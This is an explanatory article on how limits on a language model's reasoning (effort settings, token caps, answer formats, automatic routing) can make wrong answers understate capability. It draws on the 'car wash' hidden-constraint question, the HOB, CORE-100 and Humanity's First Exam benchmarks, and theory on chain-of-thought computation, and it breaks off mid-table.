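# Reasoning budgets in language model evaluation: when low-effort answers understate capability

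## What a reasoning budget is and how it can mislead a test

Many current language models can reason in writing before answering a question, and the same model may answer differently if it has to stop reasoning early. A reasoning budget is any limit on how much reasoning a model does on a question. Budgets matter when testing models because a wrong answer under a tight budget can look just like a missing ability.

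The best-known example spread online in early February 2026. The question begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ends "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash. This is a hidden-constraint question, an everyday question whose right answer depends on an unstated requirement. According to a later account by Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one gateway, people pasted the question into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and shared screenshots of mostly wrong answers.

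A model that replies "walk" may lack common sense, or it might have got the question right if it had reasoned a little before answering. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that skeptics took the wrong answers as proof that AI is not so intelligent after all. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, replies in the article that the models that fail are typically either small or running with "thinking" switched off. Hay gives no test data for this, and the remark covers two different cases. A small model may lack the ability, while a model with its reasoning switched off may have the ability and not show it, and we can't tell which is true from the answer "walk" alone.

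Even a careful tester can take both sides on whether a wrong answer shows that a model lacks the capability. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested the models for Opper, and most of them wrongly chose "walk". Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible to" the models that never got it right, but later on the same page writes that the models "don't fail because they lack the capability".

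### Tokens, reasoning tokens and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. Common English words are often single tokens, while rarer words are often split into several. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. Each new token therefore depends on what the model has already written as well as on the prompt.

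Reasoning tokens, which a model generates as it reasons before answering, make use of that dependence. On the car-wash question, the model might write that the goal is a clean car, so the car must get to the car wash. The answer "drive" then follows from text that is already there. Without reasoning tokens, the model has to choose between "walk" and "drive" from the question alone.

Let q be the question, r a piece of reasoning and a an answer. The probability that the model gives answer a is the sum of P(r | q) × P(a | q, r) over every r it might write, where P(r | q) is the probability of that reasoning and P(a | q, r) is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. A tighter budget makes short pieces of reasoning more likely or rules out long ones. With no reasoning, r is empty and only P(a | q) remains. The model's accuracy can therefore change even though its weights, the numbers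 it learned in training, stay the same.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka uses "reasoning" to mean only that the model writes out a step-by-step intermediate response, and warns against taking the word literally, as if the model reasoned like a person. According to Raschka, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between two markers. The training did not grade the reasoning itself, but the model learned to write out steps, backtrack and correct mistakes because doing so led to more correct answers. Raschka says most of today's language models are in effect reasoning models.

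Users often see none of this text. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens to developers who call its models, but it counts and bills them as output. According to its guide, a model usually generates between a few hundred and tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. A one-word answer may therefore follow a long stretch of hidden reasoning or none at all.

### The forms a reasoning budget takes

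Budgets come in several forms, and not all of them look like limits.

- An effort setting is a provider's control, with levels such as none, low, medium, high and max, that makes the model reason less or more without fixing an exact amount.
- A token limit on reasoning gives a number: for its Gemini 2.5 Flash model, Google accepts anything from 0 to 24,576 tokens.
- An output cap is the maximum number of tokens a response may contain, and on many systems it covers reasoning and answer together.
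- A prompt can set a budget in plain words, such as "Answer directly without deliberating", a phrase from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers.
- An answer format, such as a demand for one word, can leave no room to write anything before the answer.
- An automatic choice by the provider leaves it to the model, or to software in front of it, whether to reason on a given question and for how long.

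Some reasoning controls are less strict than they appear. Anthropic's *Effort* describes an effort level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google warns that a model may run over or under its token budget. An output cap, by contrast, is absolute. If a response reaches the cap before the answer is complete, it is cut off, which is called truncation. OpenAI's guide notes that this can happen before any visible text appears. The evaluator then pays for the reasoning but receives a blank response, and a scoring script that treats blanks as errors will record a failure.

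Changing a prompt rarely changes only the amount of reasoning. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car-wash question with the distance at 100 meters, 20 times under each of several prompts. The model was never right when given the bare question, but it was right 85% of the time when told to go through situation, task, action and result before concluding. That gap is far too wide for chance, even with 20 trials per prompt. The instructions made the model write more before answering, but they also made it state the task, which is where the hidden requirement lies. Jo credits the improvement to stating the task. The experiment doesn't show how much extra writing alone would have improved accuracy.

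Answer formats raise a similar difficulty. Wunderlich required the model to choose "drive" or "walk" and to fill in a field for its reasoning. The order of the fields matters a good deal, because text written after the choice can justify it but not influence it. A reasoning model may also have reasoned out of sight before filling in either field, in which case the format limits its reasoning much less than it seems to.

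For everyday questions, the automatic choice probably deserves the most attention, since it tends to give the least reasoning to whatever looks easy. Anthropic's guide says that a simple factual question may get a direct response with no thinking, and that at low effort Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. Google's guide lists easy tasks for which thinking could be off, such as answering "Where was DeepMind founded?" This is sensible for questions that really are easy, but a hidden-constraint question looks just as easy, with its short sentences and familiar setting, and a little reasoning might change the answer.

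The same thing happens in consumer products, where users may not know that anyone has made a choice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the Instant level is for "everyday questions", the higher thinking levels depend on the user's subscription, and the conversation may continue with another model after a user reaches a thinking limit. The Decoder reported that earlier in 2026, ChatGPT had an optional Auto function that switched from Instant to Thinking when it detected a more complex question. Many users had found this kind of routing opaque when it first came out, according to the same report. So two friends comparing screenshots of the car-wash question may be comparing different models on different budgets. Opper noticed that people running the same test got different results, and suspected that leftover memories and settings in their accounts were the cause.

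### What a timed exam has in common with a model test

Suppose a teacher gives a class two minutes for a problem that normally takes twenty, and most of the students fail. The teacher would be wrong to conclude that they cannot solve such problems. The time limit is a confound, meaning a feature of the test setup that affects the score and can be mistaken for the property being measured.

A model's performance is what it did under the conditions of one particular test, like the students' marks in the exam. Capability is what a model can do under some stated, reasonable conditions, such as the usual twenty minutes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes having a competence from showing it, and adds that a model that fails to show a competence may still have it. Elicitation is the choice of settings, prompts and tools meant to bring out a capability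 the model has. In the exam, it would cover the time allowed, the wording of the instructions and whether students have calculators.

The word "reasonable" matters in the definition of capability because, if any conditions were allowed, a model would count as capable of nearly everything. With enough attempts and hints, some output will be correct. Similarly, a student who solves an exam problem after a week with a tutor has shown something, but hardly what the exam was meant to test. Anyone who claims a capability therefore has to state the conditions, and they have to resemble ones people would actually use.

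Unlike a teacher who sets a time limit for an exam, an evaluator may set a limit without knowing it, because a model uses a default effort level when none is chosen. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 5 reasons at high effort by default, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, at medium. Someone who runs the same test script on both without specifying the effort level compares them at different settings while believing that only the model changed.

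### From a wrong answer to a missing ability

The step from a wrong answer to a missing ability is an argument with two premises:

1. The model failed the question.
2. The setup allowed the model to show the ability, if it had it.
3. Therefore the model lacks the ability.

A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability if the model really did fail and the setup would have let the ability show. Reading the answer is usually enough to establish the failure. It is harder to establish that the setup would have let the ability show. Without that premise, the failure shows only that either the model lacks the ability or the setup kept it from showing.

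A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the setup may have suppressed its reasoning. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. In a fair setup, a model with the ability passes 95% of the time, and a model without it passes 5% of the time by luck. A single failure then lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 5%. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the setup suppressed the model's reasoning, in which case a model with the ability passes only 10% of the time. The same failure then lowers the chance only to 33%.

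Even after ten failures in a row under that same doubtful setup, there is still a 23% chance that the model has the ability, whereas ten failures in a setup known to be fair would leave practically none. Repetition does deal with bad luck, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is right to call a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be an unstable output or an ambiguous question. But repetition can't remove a confound that is present in every run. Wunderlich ran each model ten times, always at the provider's default settings, so those runs show how steady a model's answer is at its default budget, whatever that budget was. The direct way to check the second premise is an effort sweep, running the same questions on the same model at several reasoning budgets with everything else fixed.

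Published studies seldom report the reasoning settings they used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited the literature that tests language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, starting from about 112,000 candidate papers. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. About half of all the abstracts they audited state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. They argue that a capability claim that omits the settings is a claim about one testing configuration.

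The audit measures only what authors reported, and some may have chosen the setting with care without mentioning it. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the tests, so their figures cannot show how many of the reported failures would disappear with reasoning switched on. The figures do show that most readers of this literature have to take the second premise on trust.

### Why both errors matter

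A result that understates a model's capability can spread without the test conditions that explain it. Gringras and Salahshoor give a made-up but plausible example in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, with no reasoning and no tools. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads the headline and the abstract reasonably believes the claim, which then reaches policy papers. The qualifier "reasoning off" would have stopped the claim from spreading, but it was lost at the first step.

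The stakes are higher in safety testing, where evaluators check whether a model can, for instance, carry out a cyberattack, and treat a low score as evidence that it is safe to release. If the score is low only because the budget was low, an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could discover the capability before the evaluators do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the post's title, larger evaluation budgets reveal higher results on cyber tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, which found that on certain agent tasks, changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes of model version.

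The opposite error is to blame every failure on the budget. Someone can always claim that a little more reasoning would have been enough, and no result can prove them wrong unless they name a sufficient budget in advance. Some models do lack the ability, and a failure is evidence of that even when the setup is doubtful. In the invented example above, such a failure lowered the probability that the model had the ability from 50% to 33%. A failure at the default setting also affects the person who acts on the answer, even if the model would have succeeded at high effort. Wunderlich thinks models that are right only some of the time are the most dangerous to build products on, because they can pass an evaluation and then fail unpredictably in use. A developer who dismisses such failures as a matter of settings, then ships the product with those same settings, has not fixed the problem.

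## What tests with everyday questions have found

Kévin, the Mastodon user who first posted the car-wash question, had tried it on four chat assistants, and according to Jo, all four answers were to walk. Four answers from consumer apps with hidden settings are weak evidence about language models in general. Researchers and companies have since run larger tests with the car-wash question and others like it. Most of these tests used the provider's default reasoning budget.

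### The car-wash question on 53 models

In February 2026 Wunderlich sent the question to 53 models through Opper's gateway, without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). On a single call, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then called every model ten more times. Five models were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 models were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right.

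Ten runs are enough to expose a lucky guess but not to measure reliability precisely. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of a perfect score over ten runs, so some of the five models with perfect scores may not always be right. A model that is right 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of scoring zero, so a few of the 33 models that scored zero could well be right that often. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

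Wunderlich also wanted a human comparison, so Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, put the same question and two options to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% said "drive". That is lower than Wunderlich had expected, and it seems to conflict with the claim at the top of the same page that any human knows the answer instinctively. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". If so, the human figure also reflects low-effort answers, and some of the 28.5% would presumably have changed theirs after a moment's thought.

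Nearly all the models' wrong answers argued that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the question states the distance but not the need to bring the car. Some of the right answers were based on reasoning that was no better. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the single call after arguing that walking burns calories, that food takes energy to produce, and that walking may therefore pollute more. In the ten later runs, it made much the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

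The best clue to how much of this pattern comes from reasoning budgets is a pair of Grok 4.1 variants from xAI. The variant with reasoning was right eight times out of ten, and the variant without it was never right. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. But xAI offers the variants as separate models, and they may also differ in training, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the reasoning budget.

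The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker. GPT-5 was right seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. In the data for the single run, Opper recorded 5.7 seconds for GPT-5's answer, 1.9 for GPT-5.1's and 2.3 for GPT-5.2's. The newer models may have reasoned less by default, which would explain why they did worse on an easy question. But response times also depend on the hardware and how busy it is, so they cannot establish that the newer models reasoned less.

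Other results in the same test suggest that reasoning budgets alone do not explain the failures. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was right only twice in ten runs, its Turbo version once, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro never. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, answered in about a second and was right all ten times. These results are exceptions to the pattern suggested by Chris Hay of IBM, that the models that fail are typically small or running with thinking switched off. Flash Lite's stated reason on the single run was muddled, however. It described driving as "more convenient" because of the need to transport cleaning supplies and the car.

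In a later open poll by Opper, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models answered that the user should walk and 12 that the user should drive. The share of right answers was higher than in February, but the poll covered a different set of models, and the question had become famous by then, so the answer may have been in the training data of some newer models.

### Whether the models chose before giving reasons

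Wunderlich required a reasoning field, which would have let even a model without hidden reasoning do some reasoning before it answered, but only if the field came before the choice.

The published data don't show whether the models wrote their answers before or after their reasoning. Opper's file for the single run lists each answer above the reasoning, but that may only be the order in which the software saved them. The ten-run file, Opper's *10x run results*, keeps answers and reasons in separate lists.

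In three of its ten runs, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote of the car that "you'll need to drive it there anyway for the actual washing", but still chose "walk", on the grounds that a first trip on foot to look around or pay would make sense. If the model had to choose before giving its reasons, it was already committed to "walk" when it mentioned that the car had to be there, and it had to explain that fact away. A larger reasoning budget before the choice might well have helped. If the reasons came first, the model wrote down the fact that settles the question and then ignored it, and it's less clear that more reasoning of the same kind would have changed the answer.

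The passages read like excuses for a choice already made. This slightly favors the first explanation, though a model that reasons before choosing can also produce such passages. Anyone repeating the test could remove the doubt by fixing the order of the fields and publishing that order.

### The same trap in other questions

A single question, however many models answer it, can't show how widely a failure extends. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a larger set called HOB, short for Heuristic Override Benchmark. A heuristic here is a rule of thumb, such as walking when a place is near. Each scenario sets an attractive cue against an unstated requirement. The cue may be that something is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right for the job. Li and colleagues sort the requirements into five families:

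- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means cannot do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
- Validity: a precondition fails, as when someone plans to drive on a flat tire.
- Scope: the place does not offer the service, like tire repair at a gas station.
- Procedure: a step is missing or the time is wrong, as when the store is closed.

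HOB has 500 prompts, but only 142 are basic scenarios in which the hidden requirement applies. The rest are rewrites without the requirement, variants with stronger or weaker cues, variants that state the requirement more or less openly, and controls. Li and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and had another language model grade the free-form answers. Two human annotators checked 300 responses and agreed with the grader about 90% of the time.

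The models averaged 84.2% on the 142 scenarios. Errors were concentrated in the presence family, where the average was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% in the other four. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 60% of these questions correctly, while Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, answered 29% correctly. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 58%.

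The car-wash question is unrepresentative of everyday questions with hidden requirements because it comes from the family that models find hardest and also has a strong cue. Li and colleagues wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue for 19 scenarios, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened. The strong version of the car-wash question puts the car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door" and the weak one puts it about two miles away, but the requirement is the same in both.

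HOB also shows that repeated failures on one question do not prove that a model lacks the underlying ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "walk" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but it was right more often than not on HOB's presence questions. Its failures on the car wash question therefore did not come from a complete inability to recognize that an object has to be in a particular place. Llama 4 Scout also scored zero in Wunderlich's test, but it did badly across the presence questions, so a real gap in ability is more plausible for that model.

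### Why "drive" can look like understanding

HOB's main score shares a weakness with the car-wash test. A model that has learned that driving is the safe answer to any question about walking or driving will get the car-wash question right without considering where the car is. To detect this, Li and colleagues ask a second question in which the requirement no longer applies, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash to buy a gift card. A model that responds to the requirement should now say "walk" instead of "drive".

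They turn this into a measure called selectivity. Let p_A be the probability that a model picks the constraint-respecting action, here "drive", when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it picks the same action after an edit has removed the requirement. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

S = p_A − p_R is 0 for a model that always says "drive" (1 − 1), always says "walk" (0 − 0), or flips a coin (0.5 − 0.5). Only a model whose answer changes with the requirement gets a high score, up to a maximum of 1. Ordinary accuracy on questions where the requirement applies is just p_A, so a model that always says "drive" would get a perfect score.

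Accuracy on the first version of a question, p_A, overstates a model's average accuracy over both versions exactly when p_R, the rate at which the model applies a requirement that isn't there, is greater than 1 − p_A, the rate at which it misses one that is. The average is ½(p_A + 1 − p_R), and subtracting it from p_A leaves ½(p_R − (1 − p_A)).

Wunderlich's test did not include a gift-card version, so even one of the five models with perfect scores might simply have a fixed preference for driving. BrainBench, a set of 100 brainteasers in this style, has the same limitation because, according to Li and colleagues, it scores each question in isolation.

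A model can give the right answer without giving the right reason. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) followed up Jo's experiment with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with the car wash 100 meters away. In one condition, which placed Jo's situation-task-action-result instructions inside a longer prompt, the model said "drive" in 6 of 20 trials, but only 2 of those 6 answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other answers mentioned this but did not end in a clear "drive". The scoring relied on matching phrases, so it may have missed unusual wordings, but the results make it hard to assume that "drive" means the model has understood and "walk" means it has not.

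### One hundred matched pairs

HOB contains rewrites without the requirement, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. But the rewrites also changed too many other things. The two versions of a scenario differed in length by about ten words on average, and a grader told about the requirement tended to misjudge answers to questions without it. Li and colleagues therefore built a second, stricter set, CORE-100.

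CORE-100 consists of 100 scenarios in which a small edit, often of one word, removes the requirement. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp makes it sensible to carry the item on foot. Five human raters said which action they preferred in each version, and a scenario entered the set only if at least four of them agreed on each version and the edit reversed their preference. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed. Li and colleagues fixed their selection rules before they queried any model, so they could not have chosen scenarios to make models look bad.

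Ten models then answered every prompt seven times, choosing between two labeled options. These are some of the results; the last column gives accuracy on the 16 presence scenarios when the requirement applied.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Presence scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 100% |
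| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well they all did. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. It never missed a requirement, and it ranks first by p_A alone but fourth by selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious action in both versions, including the one without the requirement.

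Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and only slightly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human score is slightly too high, because they used the same ratings to remove scenarios that confused people. The raters were also trained and paid by the hour, which may partly explain why they did so much better than the 10,000 people who answered the car-wash question for Rapidata, though the questions differ too.

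The original failure persisted in July 2026, when Li and colleagues collected these answers. Across all ten models, accuracy was 73% on presence scenarios and at least 92% in each of the other families. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. There are only 16 presence scenarios, so the figures for single models are rough, but the gap between families is much too wide to be due to sampling error. Overexposure of the car wash question doesn't explain the gap either, since a model that had memorized that answer would get no direct help with the tire question.

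Li and colleagues used the default reasoning settings throughout CORE-100, but the answer format may have limited how much some models could reason. Each response had to begin with a line giving the chosen option, so a model without hidden reasoning had to choose before writing out any reasoning. Differences between models in the table could therefore reflect different abilities or different amounts of reasoning before that first line. Li and colleagues saved the reasoning mode and budget with every response, so another researcher could sort the results by those settings. They also state that they did not vary reasoning budgets under paired scoring.

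### Easy questions, asked again and again

The car wash question became famous because failing it looks absurd. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, around questions with that quality. They started from widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, then wrote new questions that had to be easy to explain, easy for a person to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

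The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models and measured both pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct.

A model can score much higher on pass@k than on pass^k. If it has a 97% chance of being right on each independent attempt, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and reached 100% on the family version of pass@4. The same five averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^4, which requires a model to solve all four variants consistently over repeated attempts. Across all 18 models,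 the two family scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Faisal's summary that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time" is misleading, because the 8% is the share of families in which the model gave at least one wrong answer. Its share of wrong answers must be smaller.

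For a model near the bottom, the high pass@4 score suggests that it usually has the ability to answer but doesn't use it reliably. That inference is safe for a question about the colors of letters in a neon sign, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It would be much weaker for the car-wash question, because guessing at random between "walk" and "drive" gives at least one right answer in four attempts 94% of the time.

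Kelly and colleagues also compared results with more and less reasoning effort, and found that extra reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) gives a further breakdown in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*: models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. This may be because reasoning can only work on what the model has taken from the image, so a model that has registered four mugs where there are five may reason at length about the wrong number.

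A larger budget is therefore a poor remedy for most of the remaining errors on this exam. The implications for hidden-constraint questions are less clear. These are text questions, where extra reasoning helped more, but only 16 of the exam's prompts cover commonsense and physical reasoning. Its text questions also include arithmetic and rule-based symbol manipulation, where working step by step is obviously useful, so the average gain on text questions could be large even if questions like the car wash hardly benefited.

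The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions also limits the results. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but the resulting scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

### Alice and her sisters

Before reasoning models were common, researchers had already found that models answered easy questions erratically. In June 2024, Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues published *Alice in Wonderland*, a study built around a short family puzzle. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. The model has to infer that last step, much as it has to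 infer in the car-wash question that the car must be moved.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested leading models of the time on a question about numbers of brothers and sisters. Most failed badly, and even those that sometimes succeeded did so unreliably. Their success rates also varied widely when only the numbers changed, which leaves the logic the same. Someone who tested only one version could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a model.

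Nezhurina and colleagues tried to get the failing models to answer correctly by using more elaborate prompts and urging them to reconsider wrong answers. Neither worked reliably, so extra text alone was not enough for those models. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model only a few months later, and a model trained to check its own steps may use the same amount of text much more effectively. The study is good evidence that small changes to an easy question can make a model answer wrongly, but it reveals little about how current models perform with a larger reasoning budget.

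### Which tests varied the budget

Of these tests, only Humanity's First Exam set out to compare levels of reasoning effort. The results for the two Grok variants in Wunderlich's test suggest that reasoning matters, but the variants differ in model as well as budget. HOB and CORE-100 compare models and questions, not budgets. In a separate experiment on how the answer changes with distance, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" before the model had written anything. This amounts to a budget of zero, but they did not run a version with reasoning for comparison.

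The prompt experiments come closer, though changing a prompt affects more than the amount of text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in all 100 trials when it received Jo's instructions alone, but in only 0% to 30% of trials when the same instructions were inside longer prompts. Every prompt included the instructions to reason, so asking for reasoning was not enough to secure the right answer.

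A direct test would give one model the car-wash question and the gift-card question at several effort levels. The gift-card question is essential because if more effort raises the rate of "drive" equally on both questions, the model has not become more selective. The eight right answers from Grok's reasoning variant could in principle reflect such a general shift toward "drive". Li and colleagues found that some prompts similarly made models more cautious without making them more selective.

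Kimi K2 Thinking and Sonar Reasoning Pro did badly on the car wash question, and DeepSeek R1 missed many of HOB's presence questions, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee the right answer. But none of these failures occurred at a stated high effort level. Wunderlich ran the first two models at default settings, and Li and colleagues limited R1's responses on HOB to 4,096 tokens. Sonar Reasoning Pro took almost 13 seconds to give its wrong answer on the single run, one of the longest times in Opper's data, but it cited web sources in that answer and may have spent some of the time searching.

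## Why a short budget can produce a wrong answer

A model that has to answer at once can fail because the problem takes more consecutive steps than the network can carry out before its first token. It can also fail because an obvious cue, such as a short distance, outweighs an unstated requirement. Lack of steps matters a great deal in mathematics, but the car-wash question needs very few, so the short distance is the more likely cause of failure there. In that case, extra reasoning will help only if the model writes down something that counteracts the cue.

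### How written steps add computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once but can use only what the layers below it have produced, so a calculation that depends on the result of another must happen in a higher layer. A longer question increases the number of calculations the network does in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

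Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list describes 100 swaps. Following the ball swap by swap takes 100 consecutive steps, too many for a network with, say, 40 layers to do before its first token. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, every new position takes only one easy step, because the previous position is already in the text and the network runs through all its layers again for each token.

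A network could also combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which handles 100 swaps in seven rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers, so this method also fails once the list is long enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add in an idealized transformer. Without them, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve however long the input is. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps point to the same limit. What the steps add depends on how their number grows with the length of the input:

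- If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, so that 1,000 tokens of input allow about 10 steps, the gain is slight. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

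The claim that a transformer without written steps can't follow the cups through arbitrarily long lists depends on a standard conjecture about TC⁰. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, avoid the conjecture by assuming that the network rounds every number to a fixed precision, as real computers do. Under that assumption, transformers without written steps are more limited, and they provably can't track five shuffled objects through arbitrarily long lists. The researchers also prove that T written steps are enough for any calculation that a circuit with T gates can do. They then trained transformers on three tasks that seem to need consecutive steps. Models with written steps needed only a few layers, while models without them either needed very many layers or failed.

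These theorems about added power show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove limits that apply to every transformer, however it was trained. They also trained small transformers, most with four layers, on problems like the cups, with 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote down the running result solved every length, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that had learned to answer directly solved only the shorter lists. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were moves didn't solve the task either, so on problems like these a budget that covers most of the steps may still be too small.

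On two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME, He and colleagues found that erasing the written reasoning of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Part of the drop could come from the models having had little practice at answering without their reasoning, so the result doesn't show that all of those problems need long chains of reasoning.

### Why the car-wash question should need few steps

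The car-wash question takes far fewer steps than the cups question. The car must be at the car wash to be washed, so the person has to drive there rather than walk. Working that out takes two or three inferences, however long the question is. The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow, so they don't apply to a single short question and give no reason to expect a network with dozens of layers to get this one wrong.

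Jo's first prompt study also suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had the knowledge it needed. After each of the model's 20 wrong answers to the bare question, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" and the model corrected itself in 19 cases. The follow-up question nearly gives the answer away, but the model could hardly have used the hint if it did not know that a car has to be there to be washed.

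### The short distance against the need for the car

The theory of serial computation does not explain why a model would miss something it can easily work out. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* attributes the error to the stated distance, and quotes a chatbot reply that calls the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommends walking. Li and colleagues, who built HOB and CORE-100, measured how strongly the distance affects a model's answer when the model has no chance to reason.

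They took seven open models: five Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. After each question they inserted the word "Final:" and computed how likely the model was to continue with "walk" or with "drive". The model wrote nothing, so its reasoning budget was zero. The score was

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of 0 means even odds, a positive score favors walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of 9 to 1) to +13.8 (about a million to one). Only GPT-OSS-120B favored driving.

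Li and colleagues then varied the distance in the car-wash question, using 14 values from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They did the same with questions about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it were only one influence among others, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower.

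| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance favoring "drive" to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
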